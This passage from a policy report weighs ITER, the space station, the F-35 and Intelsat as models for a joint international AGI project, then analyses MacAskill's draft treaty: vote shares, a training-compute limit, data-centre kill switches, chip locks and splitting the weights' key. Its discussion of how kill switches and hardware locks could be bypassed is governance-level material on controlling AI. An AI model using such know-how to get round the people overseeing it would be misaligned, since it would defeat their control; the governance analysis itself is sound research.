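A member can leave ITER after ten years, but it still owes its share of construction. Europe can't leave, because it is the host. The treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, so Russia remains a full member despite its invasion of Ukraine. Andersen's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (2026) describes Russian and European scientists still working together on the reactor while EU sanctions have ended much other cooperation. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) calls this a dilemma for Brussels, which relies on Russian expertise and technology. Even with an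 expulsion clause, the other members would have had to find someone else to make Russia's parts.

CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024. Its choice was easier because Russia was never a member and did not supply an essential part of the accelerator.

### The International Space Station

The space station's partners divided it into modules that each could largely build and control alone. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries signed the present agreement in 1998. Each partner pays for its own hardware and registers it as its spacecraft, so that partner's law applies inside. For patent purposes, an invention made in Japan's laboratory, Kibo, counts as made in Japan. Each partner also decides whether a proposed use of its module is peaceful.

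The space station's partners share running costs mostly by trading services. Outside the Russian section, the United States is entitled to 76.6 percent of shared resources such as electricity and astronauts' time, Japan to 12.8 percent, Europe to 8.3 percent and Canada to 2.3 percent. Each owes the same share of the common running costs. Europe covered much of its share by flying cargo to the station, and later by building a section of NASA's Orion spacecraft. It also built two connecting modules for NASA in exchange for the launch of its own laboratory. Canada's main contribution was the station's robotic arm.

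NASA leads the management of the space station. The partners try to decide by consensus. If they can't agree, the American chair of the main coordinating board can usually make the decision, but has less power over the Russian section.

President Ronald Reagan proposed a space station in 1984 that was supposed to cost $8 billion and take a decade. The first module of a much-altered design reached orbit in 1998, and NASA finished its main assembly work in 2011. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2014 that the United States had spent almost $75 billion, including shuttle flights. One partner's problems could delay everyone. Russia's government was short of money, so the module with the first living quarters launched more than two years late, and no crew could move in until it arrived.

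The partners also stayed together because they depended on each other. American solar panels supply much of the station's electricity, and Russian engines help keep it in orbit. Russia threatened to leave after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 but did not. A partner can withdraw with a year's notice, and the agreement has no procedure for expelling one.

#### China's exclusion

China was never a partner in the space station. American officials worried that cooperation in space would help it build better missiles. In 2011 Congress made this policy much harder to change by passing the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special approval. European officials were more open to China, and two European astronauts trained with Chinese colleagues in 2017. But Europe could not bring China into the station if the United States objected.

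The United States had treated Russia differently, inviting it into the project in 1993 partly to give Russian rocket engineers civilian work so that they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran. Concern about missiles was behind both this invitation and China's exclusion. The invitation probably helped keep some engineers employed, while the exclusion left China to build its own station, which it began launching in April 2021 and completed in basic form in 2022. An American AI project could face the same choice between including a rival's researchers and excluding them.

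### The F-35

The United States leads the F-35 fighter jet program, and Lockheed Martin builds the jet with suppliers in many countries. Eight allies joined its development in three tiers. Belfield explains that the tiers reflected how much each country paid, how much technology it received, whether its firms could bid for subcontracts and how soon it got aircraft.

| Tier | Partners | Approximate payment towards development |
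|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | $2 billion |
| 2 | Italy, the Netherlands | $1 billion and $800 million |
| 3 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey | $100 million to $200 million each |

Belfield's own list leaves out Italy and Turkey. Turkey is the more important omission, because Washington later removed it from the programme.

A programme office in the Pentagon makes most of the decisions about the F-35. Partner countries have staff in the office and sit on a steering board. Unlike ITER, the programme did not promise each country a fixed share of the work. Firms competed for it, and some did very well. Britain's BAE Systems, for example, makes the rear fuselage of every aircraft.

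#### What the $400 billion paid for

Belfield puts the F-35's initial research and development cost at $400 billion and compares it with the cost of a data centre for a training run of 10<sup>29</sup> operations. But in 2013 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the total cost of acquiring the aircraft at $395.7 billion. Development accounted for $55.2 billion of that, about a seventh of Belfield's figure, and almost all the rest was for buying 2,443 jets for the American armed forces.

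The error matters because the members of an AI project would have to pay for a data centre before any of them got a model. Most of the F-35 money went on aircraft that the United States bought for itself over decades, and the partners paid separately for their own. The countries shared only the cost of development, of which the eight allies paid about $4.5 billion, or 8 percent. The F-35 is therefore evidence that allies will put several billion dollars into an American project in return for technology and contracts, but not that they would share a bill of hundreds of billions.

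Belfield is right about the F-35's reputation for overruns. In 2001 the Pentagon expected to spend $34.4 billion on development and $233 billion in all, for 2,866 aircraft. By 2012 the estimated cost had risen 60 percent for development and 70 percent for the whole programme, while the number of planned aircraft had fallen 14 percent. The first version entered service in 2015, about five years late. In 2024 the GAO estimated that buying, flying and maintaining the American fleet would cost more than $2 trillion over its lifetime.

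The United States paid most of the development cost overrun. The allies' payments stayed roughly the same, so their share fell from about 13 percent to 8 percent. A junior partner in an AI project might like that arrangement, but the country paying for the overruns would expect to make the decisions.

#### Britain's dispute over software

The F-35 runs on millions of lines of code. Britain wanted the source code, the human-readable version that engineers need to change a program, because without it British forces would need American help to upgrade the jet or add their own weapons. In March 2006 the British procurement minister, Paul Drayson, warned American senators that Britain would not buy the aircraft without the technology to operate it independently.

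In May, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate and upgrade the jet while keeping its "operational sovereignty". Britain signed up for the next phase in December. But in 2009 an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would get the source code. Britain instead got a place in a shared laboratory in Florida, where its staff prepare the data files the aircraft uses to recognise the radars and missiles it is likely to meet.

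Britain was the largest foreign contributor, but its threat was not very believable because it was planning two aircraft carriers around the vertical-landing version of the F-35, and nobody else made a comparable jet. Britain got something like a licence to fine-tune an AI model on the supplier's machines. It could adapt the product to its own needs, but it still depended on the United States for the next version.

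#### Turkey's removal

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019, after Turkey received a Russian S-400 air defence system. American officials feared that Russia could use the system to learn how to detect the jet. Turkey had planned to buy 100 aircraft and says it had already paid about $1.4 billion. Lockheed Martin had finished several of Turkey's jets, but the US government did not let them leave the country.

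The partners' agreement had no procedure for expelling a member, and Turkey called the decision unfair. The United States could expel Turkey anyway because it had the aircraft, the main assembly line and the software. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts, though, and the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million replacing them. Turkish parts continued to go into new jets until 2022.

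### Which of these a training run resembles

The four cases differ on three conditions that would also affect a joint AI project.

| | Military value | How members divide the work | Expelling a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Very low | They pay for one central machine | Two-thirds vote |
| ITER | Low | They make parts of one machine | No procedure |
| Space station | Low for the station, high for rocket technology | They build and run separate modules | No procedure |
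| F-35 | High | Their firms supply one main contractor | No procedure, but the United States removed Turkey |

A frontier model is closest to the F-35 in military value. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to an army as well as to a bank. This makes CERN's ban on military work hard to copy, since CERN can keep its ban easily because a particle collider is no use as a weapon. An AI project could refuse to work for armed forces, but it would have trouble controlling how members used the weights once they had them. The F-35 comparison is imperfect too, because an AI model also has enormous commercial value. Partners would want a share of the profits as well as the defence benefits, and their companies would be competing with each other.

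Training an AI model is closest to CERN in how members can divide the work. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so Japan could not train one seventh of a model at home and send it to Texas to be combined with the rest. Members could instead buy shares in one cluster, much as CERN's members pay for one accelerator.

Other parts of an AI project are easier to divide. Members could label data, test models, do safety research and run finished models in their own countries. Each country's law would apply in the data centre where it ran the models, much as each partner's law applies in its own part of the space station. If one country's tests were late, the others could often keep working, whereas ITER's vacuum vessel can't be completed until every sector arrives.

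Contributions in kind would be riskier for the training cluster. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a cluster designed to match the frontier on its planned delivery date would have about a fifth of the capacity of a leading one if it arrived a year late. A delay as long as ITER's would make it useless for frontier training. A project could still accept contributions in kind that were easy to replace, such as standard chips or electricity. It could borrow ITER's system of fixed credits, but should reduce the credit for late chips, because chips lose value quickly.

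The third condition depends on where the weights are kept. If they stay in one country, the project resembles the F-35, and the host can cut off a partner regardless of the agreement's terms. If every member has a copy, expulsion resembles leaving ITER, where a departing member keeps the licences it has already received. CERN has the clearest expulsion procedure of the four, but expulsion is a mild penalty there because the expelled state could still read the published results.

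A partner can't rely on an expulsion clause for protection, because the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program without one. A partner would be safer if it supplied something the others could not quickly replace. Russia's position in ITER shows how well this can work, but also the danger of admitting a country the other members may later want to remove.

### Two meanings of "CERN for AI"

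People who ask for a "CERN for AI" may want almost opposite things. Marcus and CLAIRE wanted shared research, while Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a worldwide monopoly with restricted access to its most sensitive work. Belfield distinguishes a general "CERN for AI" from a "CERN for AI for Good" and a "CERN for AI Safety", and notes that people have also used the name for the kind of American-led frontier project he proposes.

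These ideas differ in whether they could accept two clauses in CERN's convention, the duty to publish and the ban on military work. A shared research facility could accept both. It would rent or build a cluster, let scientists from the member states use it, and publish what they found. If Belfield's project accepted them, it would have to share its research with China and refuse to work for the Pentagon, which would remove most of the US government's reasons to pay for it. A project to build strategically important AI needs secrecy, vetted staff and rules about military use, so it is much closer to a weapons programme, even if it also produces medicines.

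A proposed "CERN for AI Safety" could publish methods for testing and controlling models while keeping dangerous models secret. Its founders would need to agree in advance on who decides what is too dangerous to publish, because otherwise a host government could classify whatever it liked.

The two kinds of project also need very different amounts of money. CERN's annual budget is a little under $2 billion. A "CERN for AI" with the same budget could run a substantial public research facility, but that money would pay for less than a third of the leading training run that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028.

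A facility could also change from one kind to the other. A cluster built for open science could train a model with military uses, and its members might then want to keep the results secret. CERN's founders made such a change difficult by requiring every member state to accept amendments to the convention in writing. An AI facility with the same rule could stay open even if most of its members came to prefer secrecy, as long as the host state respected the treaty.

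## How Intelsat gave one state control and its allies a say

The United States is unlikely to accept CERN's rule of one vote per member in an AI project it mostly pays for. The satellite organisation Intelsat instead gave members votes in proportion to how much they expected to use the satellites. The United States therefore began with a majority, but needed some of its allies' votes for the most important decisions.

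Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend this arrangement in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), and MacAskill has also proposed a treaty for a joint AI project. They set a higher bar for AGI than most authors do, requiring it to match the most capable people rather than skilled ones. They argue that anyone designing a joint government project to build AGI should consider Intelsat as well as CERN and the Manhattan Project, but they don't claim that governments should build AGI together.

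### Why the United States wanted partners

The United States could have built the network alone, since in early 1964 it was the only country that had launched communications satellites. But it had committed itself to an international system before consulting any ally.

Politics explains most of that choice. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and President John F. Kennedy asked his aides for something the United States could win. A satellite network was one option, because American engineers led in satellites. It would also carry American television and telephone calls to developing countries, and a jointly owned network would make better propaganda than one that Washington imposed. Kenny Grosselin's study of American satellite policy from 1958 to 1972 finds that the government put such cooperation ahead of short-term profit.

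Officials also wanted to head off AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States and had announced plans for its own satellites in 1960. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations. The government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) explains that three of these can cover nearly everywhere except the polar regions. They were harder to develop but could serve poor countries more cheaply. MacAskill and Hadshar think an AI project could give governments a similar chance to choose safer kinds of AI.

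Finally, the United States needed some foreign consent in any case. A satellite call to France needed a ground station in France, and an international body in which each country had one vote allocated radio frequencies.

### COMSAT

Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962. The Act called for the creation of COMSAT, which by its own account was founded in February 1963 (COMSAT 1978). COMSAT was a private company with a public task, half owned by telecommunications companies and half by the general public. Each group had six directors on the board, and the president appointed three more. The State and Justice Departments had wanted public ownership, but the Pentagon had preferred a private company because it expected that approach to be quicker.

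COMSAT cast the American votes in Intelsat and managed the whole system. It drew up the budgets, recommended which satellites to buy and awarded the contracts to build them. A committee of members set general policy, approved any contract above $500,000 and had to agree on COMSAT's pay. Firms competed for the work. If two bids were equally good, the committee tried to spread contracts in proportion to members' shares, but unlike ITER's members, no country was guaranteed a part to build.

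An AI project could copy this arrangement by making one American laboratory both the manager and the holder of the American votes. That would be quick, but the company's interests might differ from the government's. In December 1970 COMSAT's president complained to the State Department about plans to launch other countries' regional satellites, which would compete with Intelsat. The department replied that it was talking to the Europeans on the US President's instructions (Johnson 1971, *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*).

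### Quick terms and a promise

Governments signed the Intelsat agreement on August 20, 1964, two years after Congress passed the Act, partly by leaving the hardest questions for later. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) said American bargaining power might be "at its peak during the early years", while the country had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. It also predicted roughly the bargain that was made, in which the Europeans let COMSAT manage the temporary organisation in return for assurances about the permanent one.

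The United States also kept the talks small by avoiding the United Nations, where it expected developing countries to ask for one vote each and the Soviet Union to cause delays. COMSAT wanted to negotiate with each European country separately, but the Europeans refused. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reports that Britain and France said they agreed on every point and were leading the rest. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so negotiating together was their best bargaining tool. The United States insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan to counterbalance them.

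Under the promise to renegotiate, the committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. Members aimed to have a new agreement in force by January 1970. But the temporary terms would continue until a new agreement replaced them, so the United States would lose nothing if the talks ran late.

### Who could block what

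The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists each founding member's share. The shares were based on forecasts of telephone traffic. Very long domestic calls counted too, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

| Member | Votes (percent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
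| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Members split the cost, which they estimated at $200 million, in the same proportions, so the United States owed $122 million and Britain $16.8 million. If the cost exceeded the estimate, a member could decline to pay more, but its share could then shrink as others paid in its place.

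MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1 percent, which must be a slip, because they also say it could never fall below 50.5 percent. New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, leaving the United States with 83 percent of its original share. A 61 percent share would fall to 50.6 percent, but a 60.1 percent share would fall to 49.9 percent, costing the United States its majority.

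The committee tried to agree unanimously, and MacAskill and Hadshar say it usually did. When it failed, a simple majority settled ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone as long as members with another 8.5 votes attended. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's pay, the United States needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 votes if the committee had not agreed after 60 days.

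The next table shows which members could block one of those decisions if everyone else supported it.

| Members opposed | At first (12.5 votes needed) | After 60 days (8.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes |
| All 15 European members | Yes | No |
| All European members except Britain | No | No |
| Britain, France and West Germany | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | No | No |
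| All European members and Japan | Yes | Yes |

Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them, just enough for the United States to overrule all of Europe with their support after waiting 60 days. Europe could stop it only by winning over one of the three. Even during the first 60 days, Europe had to stay united, because Britain, France or West Germany could end the deadlock by siding with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

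The lower requirement applied only to the first experimental satellites and the first global system, a limit that MacAskill and Hadshar don't mention. For later satellites, Europe could withhold its agreement indefinitely.

But new members would weaken Europe's position, because the founders' shares would shrink while the requirement stayed at 12.5 votes. Once newcomers held about 4.4 percent, the United States could get those votes from them, Canada, Australia and Japan, without any European support. If newcomers reached their limit of 17 percent and voted together, the United States would not need any founding ally. An AI project that promised its founders a lasting say should therefore require the support of a fixed proportion of their votes, rather than a fixed number of votes.

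It would also need a different way of allocating votes. In Abecassis and colleagues' count of known clusters, the United States had 93 percent of the G7's computing capacity. If votes were allocated by computing capacity, the other six countries would have 7 votes in 100 between them, too few to give the United States the 12.5 it would need from them even if they all agreed with it. Allocating votes by payments would cause a similar problem if American companies paid for most of the project. The allies would have a meaningful say only if the members capped the American vote or based votes on something more evenly distributed.

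### Rockets and armed forces

Besides its votes, the United States had control because its allies had no rockets that could launch these satellites. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the agreement excluded anything about rockets. Under the policy in Rostow (1967), *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, the United States might refuse launches or satellite technology to a country that would use them in ways inconsistent with a single global system. France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their regional satellite, Symphonie, in 1974. Europe did not have its Ariane rocket until 1979.

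American export controls on AI chips could play the same part in an AI project, however generous the allies' share of the votes.

The Pentagon first wanted about half the capacity of Intelsat's satellites reserved for military use. Chayes reported that the Europeans called this a "political non-starter", and that Sweden and Austria had said they could not take part in such a system. James O'Connell, who advised President Lyndon Johnson on telecommunications, also warned that the plan would make promoting a peaceful global system appear "hypocritical", according to the US State Department's published records. The armed forces ended up with their own satellites, though the government still planned to use commercial ones for general communications. This separation made it easier for neutral countries to join Intelsat and for the United States to share control of it.

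### What became of it

Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, reached orbit in April 1965. The network covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. That was fast, although the members had aimed for late 1967. The Soviet Union had complained about the American majority in satellite talks with the United States in June 1964. It launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but this stayed small. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

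#### The promise kept

The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, though slowly. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, describes the talks in Seavey (1985), *Interview with Abbott Washburn*. Leonard Marks, the delegation's first leader, had expected to finish in one conference, but the talks lasted 27 months. Intelsat grew from 69 to 79 members in that time, and most of them wanted an international organisation rather than an American one. A compromise from Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, three years after the original target.

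The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981) reduced American control in two main ways. COMSAT would stop managing the system after six more years, and no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the new board, however much it used the satellites.

An important decision now needed the support of at least four board members who together held two-thirds of the votes. With 40 percent, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority, but to pass a decision it needed about 27 percentage points from other members, compared with 12.5 before. A decision could also pass if all but three board members supported it, regardless of their share of the votes. To be sure of blocking a decision, the United States therefore needed three other members to join it.

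The United States could have blocked these changes and kept the old terms. The new agreement could take effect only if members with two-thirds of the existing shares accepted it, and the United States still held more than half. According to Washburn, it signed because COMSAT's managers accepted that the organisation had to change as it grew. Fear of losing members may also have contributed, since any member could leave with three months' notice and Europe was getting closer to having its own satellites and rockets.

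#### Competition and privatisation

The United States entered the talks wanting to keep the ban on separate systems, but it gave way. Members could now set up regional networks after consulting Intelsat on whether the networks would cause it "significant economic harm". Intelsat's findings were only recommendations, and a member that ignored them faced no penalty.

American companies soon took advantage of this. Cowhey and Aronson's *The Great Satellite Shootout* describes how a group of would-be competitors, led by a firm called Orion that had no satellites and no known customers, began challenging Intelsat in March 1983. The United States had insisted on a single system, but it helped to end that system when President Reagan allowed competition in 1984.

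Undersea fibre-optic cables then took much of the telephone traffic. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same price, so when competition pushed down prices in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. Rich members had less reason to support this pricing after the Cold War, when winning over developing countries mattered less to the United States. In 1995 Intelsat's lawyer, Donald Wear, wrote in *INTELSAT* that telecommunications no longer needed "the patronage of national governments". The members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001.

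This was a reasonable end for a telephone network, since the members had got what they wanted from it and other companies could do the job. It is a less reassuring precedent for AI, because an organisation that also enforced safety rules would still be needed after its members lost interest in sharing the technology.

### How well the comparison holds

Intelsat's bargain worked because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The allies could accept poor terms in 1964 and ask for better ones once they had caught up. The United States could not extend its lead by using its satellites to design better ones. AI can help with AI research, so the leading country's advantage in AI might grow.

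MacAskill and Hadshar recognise this, noting that if American dominance increases, the United States may be less willing to give up influence later in return for control at the start. They also leave open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage. The project's first years might settle who holds power before the promise to allies comes due. Intelsat's talks alone took 27 months. In that time, the compute used in frontier training would grow about 37-fold at the present rate of fivefold a year.

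Allies could ask for a firmer guarantee than a conference. The cap on American votes might fall automatically once the project's models reached an agreed level of ability. Temporary terms could expire on a fixed date unless every member renewed them, so the strongest member could not gain by delaying. Neither clause would stop a government that had the weights and was willing to break the treaty, but each would make the breach obvious.

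#### Military use

AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that a project could limit its membership, perhaps to the "Five Eyes", the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It could also give a few founding members full access to the technology and a larger group less access. They add that AI might make it easier to check that nobody was using the shared models for military purposes.

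Limiting membership to the Five Eyes would make it easier to share secrets, but it would leave out the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, whose supplies the project would need most. Two levels of membership would handle this trade-off better, provided those suppliers accepted the lower level or were trusted with the higher one.

Military use would also be harder to separate from an AI project than it was from Intelsat. The Pentagon could put its own satellites in orbit without using Intelsat's. A separate military AI would need either its own frontier training run, with the chips and researchers to match, or a copy of the shared model that the armed forces could train further. A separate training run would create a second project, and using a copy of the shared model would make the allies partners in a weapons programme.

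#### Who needs whom

The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, since it can't yet replace Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chip factories. MacAskill and Hadshar think this makes a joint project more attractive to both sides, though it might slow the talks because allies could hold out for better terms.

They acknowledge that this dependence could end once the United States had enough chips to develop AGI. Intelsat continued to need its partners because it could not connect a call without a ground station at the other end, so foreign governments kept some influence after they had paid their share. An AI model in an American data centre would work without foreign partners.

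The other two differences are the size of the benefits and the role of government. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that AGI's benefits could be so large that allies would accept even a small share. That might help the members reach an agreement, but it would also give the leading state more reason to break it and keep everything. They concede that a joint AI project could be harder to set up because private companies lead the work, whereas American agencies had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled the rockets. An AI project would probably have to start with companies that already had customers, shareholders and plans, while COMSAT was a new company with no existing business to protect.

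## A draft treaty for a joint AGI project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill adapts Intelsat's rules into a plan he calls "Intelsat for AGI" and includes a treaty in plain English. The plan is unusually specific, with vote shares, a compute limit and a list of the decisions allies would share, so readers can check whether its parts work together.

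MacAskill describes the note as closer to "work-in-progress" than Forethought's usual publications. He has no plans to continue the research and expects to be wrong about many of the details. He published it partly because a sudden event could make governments want a joint project, and they would then have little time to design one.

### How it compares with the alternatives

MacAskill weighs a joint project led by democracies against three other ways of developing AGI.

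| Alternative | What the joint project might do better | What it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| American government project | Limit any one country's power, seem more legitimate, share benefits by formal agreement, and perhaps gain a larger lead | Make decisions slowly and leak more secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Reduce racing, leave more time for safety, and get better security from governments | Concentrate power and innovate less |
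| UN-led global project | Have a better chance of happening, concede less to authoritarian states, and avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Seem less legitimate and leave out China, which could lead to a race or a war |

He tentatively concludes that the joint project is the best feasible option. He thinks most of its value would come from having a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while, which would let it pause at dangerous moments, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

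Hadshar and Davidson see a monopoly as the main danger because it concentrates power. MacAskill shares that worry but hopes to deal with it by dividing control of the monopoly among several governments, so his case depends on whether that division would hold. In a footnote, he adds that he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to learn to control their models, either of which would make a monopoly less necessary.

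### Members, outsiders and the training ban

The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, to make China more likely to join later. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in return for chip factories.

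Other governments could also buy shares, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic has qualified since its stock market listing, but OpenAI would not have qualified at its March valuation of $852 billion.

Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and would have to accept checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The limit is a thousand times the limit Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC, but only twice what xAI used for Grok 4. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they double about every five months, so the limit would soon affect every leading company.

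The ban exempts less dangerous models because MacAskill wants to hold back only some abilities. In a related note, Forethought argues that a joint project should restrict AI research skills above all, while promoting helpful abilities such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. This could make companies more willing to cooperate, but it may not be technically possible, because a model that writes excellent software for a bank can probably also write software for an AI lab.

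The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the models they built. It would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but he thinks a large lead would be worth it because it would let the project stop and start development.

Countries outside the project would be in "good standing" if they trained no model above the limit without permission and did not attack members. In return, they would get a share of the profits, access to some models and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill intends these terms to give outsiders a reason not to race or steal the weights.

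### Counting the votes

Votes would follow equity, meaning each participant's ownership share in the project.

| Holder | Equity (percent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The other eight founders together | 15 |
| All countries in good standing | 10 |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23 |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them even if everyone else objected. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include hiring a lab, deploying a model, releasing its weights, judging whether a country is in good standing, amending the treaty, and setting limits on the values that developers train into the AI. Those limits should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to one country or person.

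Using a new model inside the project is not clearly on the list. A model that does AI research could transform the project before anyone proposed deploying it, so the allies should ask for a vote on internal use as well.

How far the two-thirds requirement restrains the United States depends on whose equity carries votes. Companies would get profits but no votes. MacAskill is less clear about whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes. He makes votes proportional to equity, but mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. The table shows what difference this makes.

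| Equity that carries votes | American share of votes | Votes the US needs from others for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Founders and later buyers | 57.8% | 8.9 points |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 77.6% | None |

MacAskill proposes selling the later buyers' 23 percent in stages, so the project would start with one of the last two arrangements, and the United States would begin with more than two-thirds of the votes. It would keep that two-thirds majority until governments outside the founding group held more than 11 percent of the equity with voting rights, which might never happen if companies bought most of the shares on offer.

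Until then, the only restraint on the United States would be the rule that six of the nine founders must agree to a major decision. Any four founders could therefore block one, such as the four chip countries or the four Five Eyes members other than the United States. These terms are better for allies than Intelsat's early rules, under which Britain, France and West Germany together could not block a decision.

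But the founders' rule appears only in MacAskill's summary of the plan, not in his draft treaty. Under the treaty text, the United States could initially make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. This is probably an oversight that one sentence would fix, but allied negotiators would need to make sure the treaty included it.

The founders could also permanently outvote everyone else. Together they hold 67 percent of the equity, so if they voted as a group, they would win even if all other shareholders could vote and opposed them.

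*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) uses a simple model to show how requiring several governments to agree reduces the risk of autocracy. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the leader of a democracy wants to turn the project into an autocracy. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20 percent. If four leaders would have to cooperate, it is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16 percent.

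The real risk would be higher because the leaders' choices are not independent. A frightening international crisis could push them all in the same direction, and the United States could put pressure on the other three. A commenter on the note also pointed out that nobody has tested democratic government when elected leaders could seize so much power so quickly. Most importantly, the model counts the governments whose cooperation a leader actually needs, so if the president could take over the data centres, that number would be one, whatever the treaty required.

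### Kill switches

To guard against such a takeover, MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

An even split would require a lot of construction. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The other G7 countries had less than a tenth as much computing capacity as the United States, by Abecassis and colleagues' count.

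MacAskill does not specify whether one founder could use the switches alone. If one could, New Zealand would have more power over the project in an emergency than the voting rules normally give it. A founder could also shut the project down by mistake. If each of nine governments had a 1 percent chance of doing so each year, the yearly chance of at least one accidental shutdown would be about 9 percent. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce that risk, but it would also make it easier for the United States to prevent a shutdown by persuading or threatening a few of them.

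The design of the switch matters even more. If it worked by sending a command to stop, the United States could block the command by cutting the data centre's outside connections. A safer design, like Bostrom's technical guarantee for investors, would use chips that need regular approvals from abroad, so cutting the connections would stop the chips. Belfield calls this "remote enforcement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

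The host would still have the chips, and its engineers could try to remove the lock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, published in 2025, proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around each chip, with an extra processor to enforce the agreed rules. But the paper warns that early versions may have to compromise on security. American companies design most AI chips, so the allies would need to inspect the designs for hidden ways round the lock.

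Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote *AI 2040*, has the same worry about letting the United States and China switch off each other's chips. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he also suggests a cruder method. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Either could take over the other's data centres without attacking its home territory. The staff would probably destroy the chips first, which would also stop their owner from using them.

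Putting half the data centres outside the United States, as MacAskill proposes, would give allies similar protection, but Americans may see it as a risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host countries could gain leverage over American decisions and use their own laws to demand data or change how a data centre operates. An agreement with the host also can't guarantee a data centre's physical safety. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.

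Even a perfect kill switch stops only the machines it is connected to. As Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains, companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch. If someone had copied the weights to chips outside the project, the founders' switches would not affect those chips.

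### Splitting the key

MacAskill would therefore have the founders encrypt the weights and hold the pieces separately, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. He mentions a technique called Shamir's secret sharing. The simplest way to use it would be to encrypt the weights as one file and split the key, the secret number that unlocks it, among the founders.

The technique works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and any two members should be able to recover it together. A designer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 3*x* + 7, and gives each member a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Two members can combine their points, draw the line and read off the 7. One member alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

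To require six members instead of two, the designer uses a curve whose equation includes powers of *x* up to *x*<sup>5</sup>, because it takes six points to determine such a curve. Real systems use very large whole numbers and keep only the remainders after division, which ensures that five members together learn nothing about the key.

#### Unlocking the weights without the United States

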